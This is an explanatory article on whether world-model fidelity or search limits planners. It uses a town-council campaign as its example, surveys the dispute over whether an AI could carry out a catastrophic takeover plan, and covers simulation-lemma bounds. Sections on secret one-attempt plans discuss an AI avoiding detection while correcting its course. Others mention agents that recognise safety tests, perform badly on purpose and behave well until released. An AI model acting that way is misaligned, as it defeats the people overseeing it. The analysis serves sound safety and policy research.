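# World-model fidelity as the bottleneck for planning in social and physical systems

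## Planning with an imperfect model of the world

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. A planner uses a world model to predict the next state of its surroundings from the current state and an action. Its search procedure generates candidate sequences of actions, scores them using the world model and picks one. Chess programs and warehouse robots plan this way, and people organising a wedding or an election campaign do too, though less systematically.

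A planner can fail because of its model or its search. A thorough search using a poor model finds plans that would work in the model but not in the real world, while a weak search can miss a workable plan even when the model is good enough to identify it. Roboticists routinely ask which of the two limits a planner. The same question is part of a dispute in AI safety over whether an AI system could devise a long plan with catastrophic effects, given how hard institutions, people and many physical processes are to predict.

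### The parts of a planner

Suppose a residents' group wants its town council to ban petrol leaf blowers. Nine councillors vote on bylaws, and a bylaw needs five votes to pass. The *state* is everything that affects the outcome: how each councillor leans, how many residents have signed the petition, and how much money and time remain. The group sees only part of this, such as what councillors say in public, and guesses the rest. An *action* is something the group can do, such as canvassing a street or asking a councillor for a meeting. The world model is what the organisers believe each action would do to the state. They might believe, for instance, that a meeting with Councillor Hale would probably win her vote and would irritate her rival on the committee.

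*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a world model as any approximation of the environment's transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. This definition covers the organisers' hunches as well as learned simulators, which are world models that a program has acquired from data rather than from known equations written down by an engineer. The *fidelity* of a world model is how closely its predictions about an action match what happens when someone takes it. High fidelity about everything is neither possible nor needed. The campaign, for example, needs to predict nine votes but not the weather. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes world models from perfect simulators and counts support for useful planning among the tests of a world model's quality.

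If the group could do any of ten things each week for twenty weeks, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> possible campaigns, far too many to consider one at a time. Planners therefore look ahead only to some *horizon*, the number of steps or length of time that a plan or prediction covers, and judge the state they would then be in. Looking three weeks ahead leaves a thousand sequences, which a computer can score easily. To judge the final state, planners use a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. Someone experienced in local politics has such an estimate. Four firm votes and a hearing in May look promising to her, and she does not need to picture every remaining week.

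Software planners often have these parts as separate components. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot planner in which models trained on images and text propose actions and estimate values, while a video generator simulates what would follow. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent in a text-based environment samples several candidate actions during training. A world model predicts the next observation for each distinct candidate, and a learned critic (a value function) scores the resulting state. If the world model predicts that the episode ends there, the outcome supplies the score instead.

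The value function doesn't fit neatly into either the planner or the world model. It replaces search that would take the planner too much computation, but it is a prediction learned from experience, so it can be wrong in the same way a world model can. The rest of the division is clearer. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the planner and its reward as separate from the world model, whose predictions they use. On this account, a weather emulator can be a good world model without a planner.

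### Three ways for a plan to fail

If the council votes down the leaf-blower ban, the group may have overlooked a workable plan. For example, the council's environment officer may have been willing to slip the ban into a routine update of the noise rules, but nobody asked her. The group may also have misjudged how people would respond, expecting the petition to sway Councillor Hale when she actually saw it as bullying. Or the plan may have been sound and the group may have estimated the odds correctly, but a supporter missed a close vote because he had appendicitis.

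A little arithmetic separates the three. Write V for the true probability that a plan succeeds. Let "best" be the best plan open to the group, whether or not anyone has thought of it; let "top" be the plan that the world model would rank highest if the group could score every plan; and let "found" be the plan at which the search stopped. Then

1 − V(found) = [1 − V(best)] + [V(best) − V(top)] + [V(top) − V(found)]

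The first bracket is chance, the second is the model's error and the third is the shortfall of the search. In an invented example, the best plan would succeed 80% of the time. The model's highest-rated plan is a big petition drive, with a predicted success rate of 85% and a true rate of 45%. The group is short of time and settles on a slightly worse plan, which would succeed 40% of the time. Its 60% chance of failure then consists of 20 percentage points from chance, 35 from model error and 5 from search.

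More search can change only the last bracket. A group with unlimited evenings to plan would still choose the petition drive, at 45%, because every further comparison would use the same mistaken beliefs about councillors. The last bracket can be negative if a hurried search happens to find a better plan than the one the model scores highest, and a longer search would then lead to a worse choice. Choosing a plan because the model wrongly scores it highly is called *model exploitation*, and a wider search creates more opportunities for it. More search also cannot remove the effect of chance, which is already included in V(best), the most that any choice among the available plans could achieve.

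Chu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the middle case. A customer-service agent predicts that a discount will keep 70% of the customers who threaten to cancel, but over 50 conversations it keeps 20%. The agent has assumed that these customers care about price, when most of them are angry about the service. It needs to correct its model, because searching through discounts of every size would never turn up the remedy, which is to acknowledge the complaint and pass it to someone who can act on it.

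The line between misprediction and chance is blurrier than the brackets suggest. The burst appendix was chance to the campaign, but it might have surprised the man's doctor less. *Irreducible uncertainty* is the part of prediction error that no attainable data or reasoning would remove. What is attainable can change, and a better-informed planner can foresee some of what is bad luck today. A single result usually isn't enough to tell misprediction from chance. If the group gave Hale a 70% chance of voting yes and she voted no, its estimate may still have been right. Only a series of such estimates would show whether the outcomes it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

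### Fixed plans and corrected plans

A planner fixes an *open-loop plan* in advance and carries it out without correction, but revises a *closed-loop plan* after each observation. The residents' group could draw up a calendar in January and follow it without changes, or it could meet every Monday and plan the week's work based on how the previous week went. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot crossing a grid towards a goal. In still air, both kinds of plan take the robot along the same path. When wind pushes it off course, the open-loop plan continues with the same list of moves and misses the goal, while the closed-loop plan has a move for whatever square the robot now occupies. The two plans are guaranteed to behave identically only if the model is exact, the robot's state is known and nothing disturbs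 the robot. Working out a rule for every possible state generally takes more computation than working out a single sequence of moves, so engineers often compute one trajectory and add a controller that steers the robot back towards it.

The benefit of correction depends on the length of the plan. If a world model predicts the result of each step correctly with probability 0.95, an open-loop plan that needs twenty correct predictions succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges this formula to show that a task with success probability s can have at most about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, the limit is 13 steps at an accuracy of 0.95 and about 69 at 0.99, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer plan.

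If the planner notices each failure and retries that step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Twenty steps then all succeed with probability 0.9975<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.95. The world model has the same fidelity as before, so the whole gain comes from checking each result and retrying. A mediocre model can therefore be good enough wherever feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm.

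The jump from 0.36 to 0.95 depends on the generous assumptions that the steps and the retries are independent and that failures are visible and reversible. If one of these assumptions is false for half of the failures, so that the second attempt never happens or is bound to fail, the chance of completing all twenty steps drops to about 0.59.

The twenty predictions may not be independent, which can help or hurt the planner. If they all rest on one belief, such as that the mayor is neutral, they are all right or all wrong together, and the open-loop plan succeeds with probability 0.95 instead of 0.36. But a retry then achieves nothing, because it relies on the same false belief. Language models have the same problem with retries on long puzzles. According to *LEAD* (2026), once a model is consistently wrong on even one step, completing the whole task becomes practically impossible, even with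 a majority vote over repeated attempts. A constant 0.95 is also too optimistic for an open-loop plan. Its twentieth prediction starts from the predicted result of the nineteenth, and errors tend to grow when a model's outputs are used as its next inputs, which is called *compounding error*. A closed-loop planner replaces the predicted state with an observed one at every step, as far as it can observe the state.

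Failures are much easier to detect in some settings than in others. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report on robots directed by a language model, points out that a software program exits, returns a code and prints an error when it fails. A robot that closes its gripper gets no such message and has to work out whether it is holding the cup. The report's formula for retries includes the accuracy of that check. If the check is right 90% of the time, the twenty-step plan with one retry succeeds with probability 0.60. At 80% accuracy, the probability falls to 0.26, which is worse than not checking at all. Part of that drop occurs because the formula counts a good step as lost if the check wrongly rejects it on the final attempt. This is sometimes realistic in a campaign, because a group that wrongly concludes it has lost Councillor Hale may stop talking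 to her and lose her as a result. Social checks are also slow. A friendly meeting is weak evidence of a vote, and reliable evidence arrives only on the night of the vote, when no retry is left.

Agents may not correct an error even when evidence of it is visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, programs in which a model chooses tools and acts over many steps. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In the paper's running example, which comes from a separate set of records, an agent in a simulated company sent its question to the wrong colleague and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. In 56 of the 95 runs, restarting would not have helped because it would have repeated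 the faulty plan or policy. A language model annotated the runs, and because every run in the sample had failed, the figures don't measure how often agents notice trouble and recover. They do suggest that the assumption that each failure is noticed needs evidence.

The riskiest assumption a political campaign can make is that its actions are reversible. A councillor who has declared her opposition in the local paper will find it awkward to change her mind, and a leaked strategy memo cannot be made secret again. Retries also take weeks, and the campaign has a limited number of them.

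The simple formula can also underestimate a plan's chance of success, because it treats every step as essential and many plans have slack. If each of the nine councillors independently has a 0.7 chance of voting yes, the chance of winning all nine is 0.04, while the chance of winning at least five is 0.90. Good planners look for plans that can succeed even if some steps fail. The formula also holds the later steps fixed, while a closed-loop planner can change them. The 0.36 is therefore a baseline for one rigid kind of plan and doesn't apply to long plans in general.

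### What it means for one part to be the bottleneck

The *binding constraint* on a planner is the component whose improvement would most raise its plans' chance of success. In the invented example above, it is the world model: perfect search would add 5 points to the group's chances, while a perfect model, searched at least as thoroughly, could add up to 35. The constraint can change as the model improves. Suppose a retired councillor joins the group and explains how votes are really won, so that the plan the model ranks highest now succeeds 78% of the time. The improved model also makes many more kinds of approach worth considering, and the group, which still has few evenings to search through them, finds a plan that succeeds 60% of the time. Errors in the model now account for 2 points of the shortfall and incomplete search for 18, so search is the bottleneck. A faster computer can make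 the model the bottleneck again.

The bottleneck also differs by domain. The rules of chess give a program an exact model of the board, so only the search and the value function that guides it remain to be improved. The opponent's choices are still unknown, but the program can allow for every legal reply. In the leaf-blower ban example, no such rules describe how Councillor Hale might respond.

Any claim that either the model or the search is the bottleneck needs two qualifications. First, comparing improvements requires a common measure. Doubling a computer's speed is not comparable to doubling what a planner knows about a town council, and one of the two may not be possible. Second, other factors can limit planning. In the twenty-step example, success rose from 0.36 to 0.95 with the same model and search, because the planner could see and repair its failures. Showing that a planner's model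 is poor is therefore not enough to show that its plans will fail, because that depends on how much correction the setting allows.

### Three kinds of forecast

Evidence about predictive skill often concerns a different kind of forecast from the one a planner needs. Suppose a group is petitioning a town council to pass a ban. A *passive forecast* gives the probability of an event that the forecaster does nothing to influence, such as a reporter's estimate of the chance that the ban will pass this year. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event given that another is observed, such as the chance that the ban passes if the petition is seen to reach 5,000 names. An *interventional forecast* predicts what would follow if someone made a given change, such as the chance that the ban passes if the group pays canvassers to get the petition to 5,000. The conditional and interventional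 probabilities can differ widely. A petition that reaches 5,000 names unaided is a sign that the town is angry, and that anger may be what moves the council, but paid canvassers can collect the names without it. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory says in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that a useful world model has to predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as which observations go together. A forecaster with an excellent record on passive forecasts may have had no practice at the interventional forecasts a planner needs.

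## The argument over catastrophic plans

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed several abilities at which a machine might greatly surpass people, including hacking, technology research, and "strategizing", the making of long-term plans to reach distant goals. Listing strategizing separately treats planning as a skill in its own right, one at which a machine could surpass people as chess programs do at chess. An AI system whose goals conflicted with human interests might then use that skill to take control from people or kill them. Such a plan would probably take years and depend on thousands of people who know nothing about it.

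Researchers disagree about whether any planner could successfully carry out a catastrophic plan. Some think nobody, however intelligent, can predict people and institutions far enough ahead. Others think a good planner would choose plans that need little prediction. A third possibility is that prediction is already good enough and the scarce skill is thinking of a plan that works. These views have different implications for what experiments and forecasting records should show, and they support different regulations.

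### Diminishing returns at long horizons

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept for the sake of argument that AI systems will far outperform today's humans in many fields, and that some will pursue goals over years. They doubt that such a system would have much advantage in long-range strategy. Its opponents would be people using their own AI systems for short tasks, such as writing secure software. The long-range planner would therefore have to win by planning further ahead, where they think extra skill helps least.

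Their reason is that prediction error grows the further ahead one looks, until the best method does no better than a rule of thumb. A large computer model of the atmosphere is useful for predicting tomorrow's temperature, but for a particular day next spring, the best guess is the average for that date. Skill helps most between these extremes. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those that no method can.

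Barak and Edelman illustrate the point with a company whose AI adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The directors could follow the reasoning and check the market share later. An AI chief executive might instead pursue a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess whose only justification is an enormous tree of possible replies. The benefits would arrive only if the company followed the strategy to the end, so the directors would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because real events soon depart from any tree of moves and countermoves. Separately, the directors' distrust might keep an AI system from becoming chief executive, but a system acting on its own behalf would not need a board's approval.

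The essay uses the army entrance test scores of Swedish men as evidence from human careers. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, economists about 1, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

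The Swedish scores are weak support for this. Doctors also score far below 3 standard deviations, and nobody concludes that medicine has little use for cognitive skill. The essay counts decisions involving more people as longer-range, yet the chief executives' average scores rise with company size, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest. Barak and Edelman also decided themselves which jobs were longer-range. One reader objected that scientists follow long research programmes, while many companies plan only as far as the next quarter.

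A deeper problem is that the scores show whom voters and boards choose, but don't directly measure how much more a cleverer leader would achieve. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, suggests that the job may also require something like charisma. If few people have both charisma and high intelligence, boards will accept less intelligence to get charisma, even though intelligence still helps. Barak and Edelman answer a similar objection by arguing that companies paying such high salaries would already have hired cleverer executives if that worked. This assumes that boards can recognise a good executive, but the same essay says that how to evaluate chief executives is controversial and that success can be hard to tell from failure even in hindsight.

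### A ceiling for any intelligence

Physics offers a firmer argument for a limit. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask what a mind with unlimited intelligence and computing power, but still bound by the laws of nature, could predict about a chaotic system. Such a system is deterministic, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by one day, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by about ten. Measurement can never be perfect, so some forecasts are impossible for any mind. The system's statistics, such as average rainfall in April, often remain predictable, though.

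Tasks therefore differ in how far a machine could exceed human skill. AI Impacts compares three games. Children learn to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a machine can do no better. Computers have shown that chess leaves a great deal of room for improvement on human play. Planning a pinball shot several bounces ahead leaves almost none, because the ball's path is chaotic and no player can predict it.

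Plans built on a long chain of precise effects are the most vulnerable to chaos. In one such story, an AI on a sealed computer says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, and this eventually leads to everyone's death. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something nobody could have predicted. It also admits that few people's worries about AI are based on them.

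The argument is harder to apply to individual people. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing in less than a second, so a machine might be unable to manipulate someone by simulating their brain and testing remarks on the simulation. But con artists manipulate people without such simulations, and AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable by other means, such as imagining oneself in the other person's place.

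AI Impacts also doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion. It thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, because many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and because chaos reduces the advantage of intelligence without removing it. The number of years ahead is also not a good measure of a prediction's difficulty on its own. Errors in predicting the slow flow of rock inside the Earth would probably take 100,000 years or more to grow large, while errors in predicting a pinball's path grow large within a few bounces.

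Politics may be harder to predict than the weather, because governments and companies react to one another's moves. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* contrasts this with carrying an umbrella, which doesn't stop the rain. But nobody has proved that a parliament or a market is chaotic in the mathematical sense, so a limit on how well they can be predicted is a plausible guess, and nobody knows where it would lie.

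### Whether people are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a low ceiling without relying on chaos theory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they say that many tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They concede that these predictions need to be more precise, since a machine might win only because people lose patience or state their probabilities badly.

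Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates three kinds of limits on human ability: computational (as in chess), knowledge (as in medical research), and intrinsic (as in writing). For a planner, a computational limit restricts search and a knowledge limit restricts the world model. Only intrinsic limits also cap what machines can do. Medical researchers don't know which new drugs will work because nobody has run the trials. A machine wouldn't know at first either, but it could also learn from trials, so a knowledge limit would slow it down without stopping it.

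*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an online reply, argues that we can't judge how random the world is from how well humans understand it. Its best example is the prediction of protein structures. By its account, human accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before AlphaFold, a learned system from Google DeepMind, reached about 90%. The apparent limit came from the methods then in use. Politics is a less promising subject. A given protein usually folds in much the same way each time, and laboratories had already worked out many thousands of structures for AlphaFold to learn from, but there is no such collection of near-identical elections.

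The reply also notes that chess players often underestimated computers. In 1996 the chess master David Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue six games to none. Kasparov won that match by only four to two and lost the rematch a year later. Levy's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident statements about what machines will never do. But a chess program has an exact model of the board, so its success doesn't show how far ahead anyone can predict an election.

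*AI is Not Normal Technology* is premature in claiming that evidence is already falsifying both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. On forecasting, it cites an estimate that language models trail the best human forecasters by about 20% and could catch up by mid-2027. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* similarly quotes Tetlock as saying that AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans". Catching up would be compatible with the prediction, and levelling off at that point would support it. To refute it, machines would have to pull clearly ahead of teams of skilled forecasters. On persuasion, the reply cites an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in one-to-one debates, but changing one's mind in a debate is not the same as acting against one's interests. It also mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. These are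 closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but individual cases can't show whether machines are more persuasive than people.

If a low ceiling on prediction is what limits planners, better models should beat simple rules by a wide margin at short range, and that margin should shrink as the horizon grows. Forecasters with very different methods, human and machine, should end up with similar scores on distant events. Extra intelligence should also add little to the success of projects that last for years.

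### Plans that avoid the unpredictable

Critics object that the argument from chaos would rule out ambitious plans by people as well as by machines. Its premises, that chaotic systems are everywhere and that ambitious plans require prediction, apply equally to people, who have nevertheless travelled to the moon. To rule out only the machines' plans, one would also have to assume that people have already found nearly all the regularities a planner could use. Anyone who expects another century of scientific progress must think that many remain to be found, and a machine might find some of them first.

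This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it doesn't show that the undiscovered regularities are the kind a takeover would need. A century of progress could consist of better batteries and new drugs, without any laws of how committees vote.

A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable. Readers on the forum LessWrong made this point in reply to a copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* posted there. One suggested that a machine asked to solve a problem would return a plan that avoids predicting unpredictable things. People often do this, as when a couple hires a marquee for an outdoor wedding because they can't know whether it will rain. Another reader noted that an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic.

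Some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not. A dropped glass will predictably break, although nobody can say where the pieces will land. One of the LessWrong readers thought that unpredictability limits what an AI system can precisely aim for much more than the damage a destructive one might do. If so, Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger against a system that aims to run the world for decades than against one that aims only to wreck it.

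A planner that can't avoid an unpredictable system may still be able to control it. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, is a standard example of chaos, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright. Similarly, a person can balance a broom on her palm without knowing which way it would fall if she stopped, because she watches it and keeps moving her hand.

A closed-loop plan lets the planner correct errors along the way, which is especially useful when errors grow exponentially. Suppose the planner's error doubles every day and the plan fails when the error reaches eight times its initial size. Without correction, the plan fails after three days. If the planner checks every evening and brings the error back to its initial size, the error never more than doubles, and the plan can continue for years.

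Other readers discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that steering a chaotic system requires continual intervention, and that a planner who loses contact with the system loses control of it. People inside the system can also intervene. Suppose an outsider keeps nudging a committee towards a certain vote. The chairman, who talks to the members every day, can undo each nudge with far less ingenuity than the outsider needed to devise it.

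If planners can get around unpredictability in these ways, their success should depend more on how often they can observe and act than on how well they forecast. Two planners with equal forecasting scores could achieve very different results, and a planner that can no longer observe should do much worse.

### Secret plans with one attempt

The pinball player and the person with the broom can practise, make corrections openly and try again if they fail. A plan to take power from humanity may allow little of this.

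The first difficulty is that a planner could not practice its whole plan. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but, as Barak and Edelman note, nobody can reset the real world. A planner could still rehearse parts of its plan, for example by making thousands of harmless requests of a certain kind to learn how people respond, as marketing departments do. But it could not rehearse the response of governments that have just discovered what it is doing, so it would have to rely on its world model in a situation unlike any it had learned from.

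Correcting a secret plan is risky, because each observation or adjustment might expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that every intervention has a 2% chance of alerting someone who can stop the plan. Over two years, a planner that intervenes once a month remains undetected with probability 0.98<sup>24</sup>, or about 0.62, and one that intervenes every week with probability 0.98<sup>104</sup>, or about 0.12. Weekly correction keeps the plan closer to its course but makes discovery much more likely. The real chance of detection would vary with the action, and the trade-off is severe only for plans whose individual steps look odd. An AI system that manages a company's purchasing, for example, can adjust its orders every hour without making anyone suspicious.

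Having a single attempt also makes statistical knowledge less useful. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but on a wheel with one zero it wins about 51% of even-money bets. After 10,000 equal bets, this small edge gives it a more than 99% chance of being ahead. If it had to stake everything on one spin, it would have about a 49% chance of losing everything. A planner about to take an irreversible step faces the same problem unless it can predict the outcome of that particular step.

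A machine with a catastrophic plan could improve its chances by preparing several routes to the same goal. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that a machine needs only one strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every possible strategy fails. That is a fair criticism of their title. But the machine would also have to distinguish the strategy that works from the many that only look good in its world model, which again requires prediction. A failed attempt at one route might also alert people to the others.

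There could also be many such machines. If 100 of them each had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. The attempts would probably not be independent, since an early failure would make people more vigilant.

### How rare good plans are

A planner that predicts well may still fail because so few of the possible plans work. Someone who has forgotten the four-digit combination of her bicycle lock has a perfect model of the lock, since she knows that exactly one of 10,000 combinations opens it, but she may have to try them all. If the lock clicked whenever she had a digit right, she would need at most 40 attempts, ten for each digit. The click acts as a value function, because she can use it to recognize progress before the lock opens. How hard it is to find a long plan depends largely on whether there are signs like this along the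 way.

Many goals have intermediate measures of progress. Money and influence help with almost any plan, and a planner can easily tell whether it is gaining them. Barak and Edelman call a strategy "greedy" if every step makes measurable progress. They doubt strategies whose early steps look like losses and that pay off only when the whole sequence is complete. These are also the hardest to find by search, so they would be rare whether planners are limited by world-model fidelity or by search.

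One of their arguments is in fact about search. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, an untrained system rarely receives it and has little to learn from. When each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the system completes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts and a 100-step task about once in 38,000. The odds would be the same even in a perfect simulator, but cheap computing can make it practical to run enough attempts there. In the real world, each attempt takes time and may do damage.

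Bostrom treats strategizing as a power in itself, which makes most sense if search is what limits planning. A machine that generated and compared plans much faster than people would then have a real advantage, as computers do in chess. Mathematics also has exact rules, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. A plan to change a government's policy is different, because nobody can check it line by line. The only way to test it without trying it is to predict what would happen, so even if good social plans are rare, a planner needs a good world model to recognise one.

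An experiment could still test whether search or the world model limits a planner. It would give the planner more search time, keep the world model fixed, and compare the predicted and actual success of the chosen plan. Both should rise if search is the limit, but if the model is the limit, predicted success will keep rising while actual success levels off or falls because the planner exploits the model's errors.

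### What a regulator would measure

The dispute matters for policy because some researchers want governments to restrict planning agents directly. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and tightly control the resources needed to build them. It defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to better serve a given goal over a long horizon.

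The lead author, Michael Cohen, said in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner will be good at maximising its reward, and that to be sure of the maximum it has to eliminate anything that might interfere, including people. He added the condition that a takeover has to be possible for the agent. The other disputes are about whether that condition holds, since an agent can have a motive for a takeover without having a plan that would work.

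Cohen doubts that safety tests can show whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape human control, because testers would have to offer it one. A real opportunity is too dangerous, and an agent that recognises a fake one has a strong reason to behave well until its developers release it. Neither the agent nor the people guarding against it can rehearse a real takeover attempt.

Regulators would therefore need some other way to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources and training needed to produce them. One possible measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, though he calls it crude. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he expects their plans to be no more effective than a person's.

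Training compute doesn't cleanly measure either prediction or search. Training can produce a world model and a value function, but much of the search may happen while the system is in use. Osogami objects in *Position* (2025) that training compute can therefore be misleading for agents that plan by search. A developer could let a finished system search for a hundred times longer without increasing its training compute.

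Suppose that a regulator instead set one threshold for search compute and another for skill at predicting people and institutions. They would cover different systems:

| Hypothetical system | Exceeds the search threshold | Exceeds the prediction threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A program that spends weeks optimising delivery routes | Yes | No |
| An excellent election forecaster that takes no actions | No | Yes |
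| An agent that compares a few plans using an accurate model of how officials behave | No | Yes |
| An agent that compares millions of plans using the same model | Yes | Yes |

The agent that compares only a few plans is the difficult case. If good plans are rare, it will probably miss them, and a search threshold can safely exclude it. If prediction is the limit, this agent may be among the most dangerous, and a search threshold would restrict the delivery software but not the agent. A prediction threshold would cover the election forecaster, even though it would become part of a planner only if someone added a search procedure. Regulators would also have to test predictive skill, and by Cohen's reasoning an agent that recognised the test might deliberately do badly, whereas heavy use of computing power is harder to conceal.

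If planners can work around what they can't predict, the danger depends more on how long an agent can observe and act before a person intervenes. *Position* proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. Cohen has designed a related safeguard, in which an agent talks to a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it has no incentive to plan for anything that happens outside.

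Barak and Edelman also recommend building AI systems restricted to short horizons, because they expect most of the benefits to come from such systems. If they are right, a ban on capable long-term planning agents would sacrifice few benefits. If long-range planning gives machines a large advantage, the ban would be far more important and far harder to maintain, because any company or country that obeyed it would fall behind those that did not.

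## What can be proved about model error and search cost

Researchers have proved results about how quickly a model's errors add up and how quickly the computation needed for search grows. The proofs concern worlds far simpler than a social system such as a parliament. The usual one is a *Markov decision process*, which has a list of states, a list of actions and a fixed probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Each step gives a reward. The planner looks for a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, so it can respond to whatever happens.

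A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count: a reward t steps from now counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its size. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This total is roughly the number of steps that matter, so these proofs use it as the horizon.

### How one-step errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how wrong a model's estimate of a policy's value can be when the model is slightly wrong about where each action leads. It measures the one-step error by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities over all possible next states. A distance of ε means that the model has put ε/2 of the probability on the wrong states, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where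 it is missing and once where it is extra.

Let R be the largest reward a step can pay, and let D be the largest gap, over all states, between a policy's true value and the model's estimate of it. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The model can get that average wrong in two ways:

- It has put up to ε/2 of the probability on the wrong states. No state is worth less than 0 or more than R/(1 − γ), so this changes the average by at most εR / (2(1 − γ)).
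- Its estimates of what the next states are worth may themselves be wrong, by at most D.

Both errors lie one step ahead, so they count for γ of their size:

D ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)²)

If the model also mispredicts rewards by up to r per step, the limit rises by r/(1 − γ). The horizon enters the main term twice because a small amount of misplaced probability can remove all the reward that would have followed, and the same error can recur at every step.

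With R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the lemma allows an error of 0.045 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, and about 5 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. Making the horizon ten times longer makes the allowed error about ten times larger as a share of the maximum, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

For very long horizons, the lemma's limit exceeds the highest value any policy could have. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to double counting. The derivation counts another ε/2 of the probability as misplaced at every step, even when nearly all of it already is. They instead track the share of the probability that the model still has right, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε/2)<sup>t</sup>. This lower bound approaches zero but never becomes negative. The table compares the two limits for R = 1 and ε = 0.001.

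| Discount factor | Most a policy could be worth | Error allowed by the simulation lemma | Error allowed by Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 333 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 8,333 |

These figures are for the worst case, and Lobel and Parr describe an example that reaches it. In their example, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a small chance, ε/2 per step, of moving to a second state that gives no reward and has no exit. The model's errors all lower the predicted return.

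Most errors do less harm. If the planner can recover quickly from a mistake, so that no state is worth more than 2 points above any other, the same derivation with 2 in place of 100 gives a limit of about 0.1 at γ = 0.99, instead of 5. The harm from a given error therefore depends heavily on whether the planner can undo its mistakes. It also depends on where the error occurs. In slides for a University of Washington course, Jamieson proves the lemma as an exact equation in which each one-step error counts in proportion to how often the policy is expected to visit the state where it occurs, so errors in states the policy never visits have no effect.

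A policy chosen with the model can be worse than the best policy by up to twice the error limit. Lobel and Parr point out that the model may underestimate the best policy's value by the full limit and overestimate the chosen policy's value by the same amount. At γ = 0.99, the gap could be almost 10 points.

The lemma guarantees little about the accuracy of a policy's predicted value unless ε is small. If a political model misplaced 5% of the probability at each step (ε = 0.1), Lobel and Parr's limit would allow an error of 3 points out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 83 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. These limits don't show that long political plans fail, because someone with a poor model of a town council may still have a good plan.

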